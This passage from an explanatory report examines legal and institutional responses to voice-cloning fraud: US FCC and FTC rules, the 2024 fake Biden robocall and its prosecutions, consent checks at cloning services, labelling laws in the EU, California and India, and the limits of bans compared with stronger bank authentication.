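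The FCC may also loosen the rule itself. The Club for Growth, a conservative group, has asked it to let political callers use artificial voices without consent. The group argues that a conversation with a voter deserves at least as much protection as a message about a parcel (ABC News, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, 2026). Laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply. On 30 October, four days before the midterm elections, the Electronic Privacy Information Center was still urging the FCC to refuse (EPIC).

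The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has a broader rule, in force since April 2024, that bans posing as a business or government body in trade by any method. Such deception was already illegal, but a 2021 Supreme Court decision had made it harder for the agency to recover victims' money, and the rule restored a way to do so. It also allows civil penalties, which in 2025 were up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC brought five cases under the rule in its first year.

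The FTC's impersonation rule does not cover someone who pretends to be a private individual. A criminal who clones a grandson's voice to get money from his grandmother commits fraud but does not break the rule. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to cover impersonation of individuals, but it had not done so by the end of 2025.

### The fake Biden robocall

On Saturday 20 January 2024 Steve Kramer, a political consultant, emailed a magician in New Orleans a script telling New Hampshire Democrats to save their votes for November instead of voting in that Tuesday's presidential primary. The magician used ElevenLabs voice-cloning software to make two versions in President Biden's voice and sent them back 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. On Sunday evening a calling company placed 9,581 calls with the message.

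The number that Kramer made appear on people's phones belonged to a former state party chair who was helping to run a campaign for Biden. He found it in public filings, and he wanted a local number because people are more likely to answer one. Investigators traced the calls back to him through the phone companies, according to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024).

| Proceeding | Result |
|---|---|
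| FCC against Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls | $1 million settlement, August 2024 |
| FCC against Kramer | $6 million fine, September 2024, which he refuses to pay |
| Voters against two calling companies | The companies agreed to a compliance plan, May 2025 |
| New Hampshire against Kramer | Acquitted on all 22 charges, June 2025 |
| Voters against Kramer | $22,500 in damages and a nationwide ban on repeating the conduct, November 2025; he refuses to pay |

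The FCC fined Kramer the equivalent of $626 a call for the false caller ID, not for the cloned voice. Caller ID law forbids displaying a misleading number with intent to defraud or cause harm, whatever the caller says. Inside Global Tech (2024) points out that the FCC did not accuse Kramer or Lingo of breaking the robocall act. Kramer could have received the same fine if he had used a human impressionist, and he would have avoided it by displaying his own number.

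The criminal charges concerned the message itself. Kramer faced 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each with a maximum of seven years in prison, and 11 lesser counts of impersonating a candidate. He testified that he wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers argued that the suppression law did not apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary, making it a meaningless straw poll. They also said that he had impersonated no candidate, since the recording never gave Biden's name and Biden was not on the ballot. The jury acquitted him, apparently accepting these arguments (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). A similar call before an ordinary election might well lead to a conviction, because two of the three arguments depended on that unusual primary.

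The voters won their civil case by default because Kramer did not appear. Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls* reports that the judge awarded $7,500 to each of the three who had sued. Kramer told reporters that he had ignored the suit because a jury had already acquitted him (Insurance Journal, 2025).

The authorities identified everyone involved, which is unusual in voice fraud, but got more from the companies, which had customers and a continuing business to protect, than from Kramer, who planned the calls. The League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens* dates the deal with the two calling companies to 29 May 2025, six months before the judgment against Kramer.

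Some phone companies have little to lose from penalties. In *Testimony of Paul Benda*, given on behalf of American banks at a Senate hearing in July 2026, Benda (2026) described shell providers that carry a large illegal calling campaign, incur penalties and disappear without assets. Within two months of opening, one provider carried more than 136 million calls in a single month, most of which appeared to be illegal. Benda asked Congress to make providers post a bond of up to $100,000 before they start operating. Banks have an interest in shifting responsibility to phone companies, but a bond would address the problem of unpaid fines.

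### Making cloning services answer for their customers

The FTC's 2024 proposal would also make a company liable for providing a product that it knows, or has reason to know, a customer is using for unlawful impersonation. Since July 2024, Tennessee's ELVIS Act has allowed people to sue distributors of software whose main purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. General cloning services fall largely outside that wording, because most of what they produce is lawful.

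A voice-cloning service can check whether a speaker has consented, even though it cannot know what the customer intends. In 2025 the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports examined six such services and found that only two, Descript and Resemble AI, had meaningful safeguards against cloning someone without consent. The other four, including ElevenLabs, asked customers to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice.

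Descript, for example, asked for a recording of the speaker reading a consent statement. A rule requiring this everywhere would probably have made the Biden recording harder to produce, since the magician could not have asked the president to read one. He could still have tried to fake the statement with a program that didn't require consent. The three programs that Hong and colleagues tested against voice matching are free to download, and no company checks for consent before someone uses them.

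A developer can also withhold a model from public release, as OpenAI did in March 2024 with Voice Engine, a voice-cloning tool it had built in 2022. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI says its voice cloning tool is too effective for public release*, the companies testing it had to obtain the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic, and OpenAI watermarked the audio.

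The decision to hold back the technology came two months after the fake Biden call, when anyone could already buy a voice clone elsewhere. At the Federal Reserve in July 2025, Sam Altman conceded that holding it back "does not mean it does not exist" and said he expected some bad actor to release it, Lichtenberg reported.

Withholding a tool can still delay its spread, which matters if institutions use the time to change their practices. Several large institutions still offered voice verification in 2026, two years after OpenAI had advised banks to drop it. By withholding its voice-cloning tool, OpenAI may have kept one good tool from some amateurs, but banks that went on accepting voices as proof of identity wasted most of the benefit.

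### Requiring labels

Labelling laws apply to honest and dishonest users alike. They mostly place the duty to label on companies that make generators or distribute generated media.

| Law | Who must act | Main duties | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Makers of generators; organisations and professionals who publish deepfakes | A machine-readable mark on synthetic output; disclosure of deepfakes | 2 August 2026, under the act as adopted in 2024 |
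| California AI Transparency Act | Makers of generators with over a million monthly users | A hidden mark in images, video and audio; a visible label as an option; a free detection tool | 2 August 2026, after a delay from January |
| India's amended IT rules | Online services that create or host synthetic media | Visible labels; lasting metadata; faster removal of unlawful content | 20 February 2026 |

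Legislators have repeatedly adjusted these laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks. That December it published the first draft of a voluntary code of practice, which recommended combining several kinds of mark because none is reliable alone. India's government considered requiring labels to cover at least 10 per cent of an image, but dropped that from the final rules. California will extend its law to large platforms in 2027 and to makers of cameras and phones in 2028, when new devices must let users embed a provenance record.

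All three allow ordinary uses. The European rule exempts tools that only help with standard editing, and the Indian rules exempt routine changes made in good faith. Without such exemptions, most photographs taken on a phone would need a label, and viewers would soon ignore the labels.

Labels help a casual viewer more than they help an institution checking evidence. Suppose 30 of the 100 pictures in someone's feed are synthetic, and the law gets 27 of those labelled. Only 3 of the 73 unlabelled pictures are then synthetic, or about 4 per cent, down from 30 per cent before labelling. But a claimant who sends an insurer a generated picture of a dent will remove the label or use a program that never added one, so the insurer's check for labels mostly filters out pictures whose makers did not mean to deceive anyone.

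The three unlabelled pictures may also become more persuasive, because viewers learn to expect a label on anything synthetic. The benefit of labels will depend on compliance, which was patchy among platforms in Indicator's tests.

It is too early to say whether the laws have reduced fraud. India has no separate national count of voice-cloning cases, according to Seth, so nobody can compare the number of cases before and after the new rules. It recorded 2.8 million cyber-fraud complaints of all kinds in 2025.

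### Rights over a face or voice

In 2025 Denmark's government proposed adding a right over one's own face, body and voice to its copyright law, with a planned start of 31 March 2026. People could demand that platforms remove realistic digital imitations made without their consent, and could seek compensation. Parody and satire would stay lawful. Protection would last until 50 years after the person's death.

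The NO FAKES Act, which members of both parties reintroduced in the US Congress in April 2025, would create a similar national right over digital copies of a person's voice and appearance. It would make companies liable for products designed mainly to produce unauthorised copies, and platforms liable if they do not remove copies after notice. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025. Groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid being sued.

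A likeness right lets the person imitated in a fake sue, but that person is often not the one who was deceived. If a scammer clones a grandson's voice to take money from his grandmother, the grandson could sue over the use of his voice, but the grandmother would have to rely on fraud law. The right also doesn't help when a forger invents a person or fakes an image of a damaged car, because nobody's likeness is used.

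The law is more useful when the picture itself does the harm, as with fake sexual images. Victims want these images removed whether or not anyone believes they are genuine. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes publishing such images without consent a crime, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

### Why an institution should not rely on a ban

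A government can regulate a company that sells cloning software, but it can't recall copies of a model that people keep on their own computers. Many offenders are also abroad. Benda describes transnational networks that already had stolen data, money mules and fake websites before they added generative AI. An Italian court could convict whoever received Fideuram's money in China and Hong Kong, but recovering the money or extraditing the offender would depend on another government.

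The available figures are not evidence that bans have stopped impersonation. In 2025, 14 large American banks identified, on average, 26,196 scams in which criminals posed as the bank, 150 per cent more than in 2024. The FTC's rule was in force throughout 2025. These figures cannot measure the rule's effect, because the banks may have become better at spotting such scams and there might have been even more without the rule.

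A ban can also do harm if a bank treats it as a reason to keep a weak check. With f again as the share of calls that are attacks, let f* be the break-even share. A ban that deters a share d of attacks justifies keeping the check only when

d > 1 − f*/f

The imaginary call centre with a million voice-checked calls a year broke even at about 145 attacks. To break even, the ban would have to deter 64 per cent of attacks if the centre faced 400, and 89 per cent if it faced 1,330. A ban most easily deters offenders who live nearby and have something to lose, so a bank whose attackers are mainly professionals abroad should assume that d, the share of attacks deterred, is small.

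### What bans are still good for

In Herley's terms, a ban adds the expected penalty to the cost of each attempt, which affects some attacks more than others. If one attempt in 100,000 led to a $53,088 penalty that the offender actually paid, each attempt would cost 53 cents more. That would make a robocall campaign unprofitable if it earns a few cents a call, but would hardly affect an attack on a bank account that brings in hundreds of dollars on average. Bans are therefore most useful against cheap mass deception by people within reach of the law. Deceptive election calls fit that description, and the law could punish them before voice cloning was cheap. The two men behind calls in 2020 that falsely threatened postal voters with arrest faced criminal charges and a fine of about $5.1 million.

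Better authentication protects future customers, but existing victims also need redress. A law can require refunds, get a recording taken down, or stop someone from doing it again. The Kramer judgment shows how weak such remedies can be when the defendant will not pay, but it also gives the voters a court order they can try to enforce.

Bans can also reduce fraud while banks change their authentication methods. A bank may need several years to move customers from voiceprints to passkeys, and longer for some. In the meantime, a law that makes consent checks standard at the main cloning services takes the easiest tools away from the least skilled criminals. This argument holds only if the bank has set a date for retiring voiceprints. Otherwise the ban becomes an excuse to keep using them, as critics fear.

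The best reason for a ban is to protect people who can't switch to another form of authentication. A parent who hears their child crying on the phone can't replace the child's voice with a passkey. In the scams that Benda describes, the caller claims that a relative is under arrest or in hospital, and a second person may pose as a lawyer or doctor. The caller forbids the victim from contacting the rest of the family.

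Families can protect themselves against voice cloning to some extent. Benda and Seth both recommend agreeing on a private code word in advance, and hanging up to call the person on a known number. These precautions take little effort and don't depend on how good the clone is. But a frightened parent may forget to ask for the word, or accept an excuse when the caller can't give it, and a child who really is in trouble may forget it too. People should not have to question their families like this on every call, so the state has good reason to pursue those who use cloned voices to impersonate relatives, even though it will catch only some of them.

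### The banknote conditions applied to voices and images

Governments do protect banknotes by law, but the law is only one of several conditions that make the defence work.

| Condition that protects banknotes | Voices and unsigned images |
|---|---|
| One issuer can redesign the note | Nobody can issue people with new voices, and camera makers can add signatures only to some devices |
| Common machines can't reproduce the security features | Cloning software reproduces the very features that a listener recognises |
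| A few manufacturers can block copying | Large services can check consent, but people can alter or replace free programs |
| Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to make a full copy | Film-makers, satirists and patients who have lost their speech all have lawful reasons |
| Anyone can check a note, and whoever accepts a fake loses money | Listeners often can't hear the difference, though they can call back |
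| Someone has to spend the notes in person | One program can make thousands of calls |

The first two conditions are technical, and legislation can't create them. The fourth explains why laws on synthetic media need so many exemptions. Printers can be designed to block all copying of banknotes, but a voice generator that blocked every imitation of a real person would also prevent a patient from recreating the voice she had lost. The offence therefore has to depend on deception or lack of consent, which are harder for a machine to detect than a watermark.

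Law can do more about the third and sixth conditions. It can require the large services to check for consent, much as central banks persuaded copier makers to block the copying of banknotes, although free programs will escape the requirement. It can also make cloned voices harder to use. Even with a perfect clone, a criminal needs a phone connection to reach the victim and an account to receive the money, and companies that are already regulated provide most of both.

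Benda's proposals to Congress focus on these channels, and none would make cloning services liable. Besides the bond, they would require verification that a business has the right to use the number it displays, ban "SIM farms" (devices that send calls through many SIM cards to hide their origin), and give the FCC power to act against a major spoofing campaign within 24 hours where practicable. Phone companies would have to collect much more information about business callers, which would cost a small charity proportionately more than a bank. Criminals can also move to messaging apps, as in the Fideuram case.
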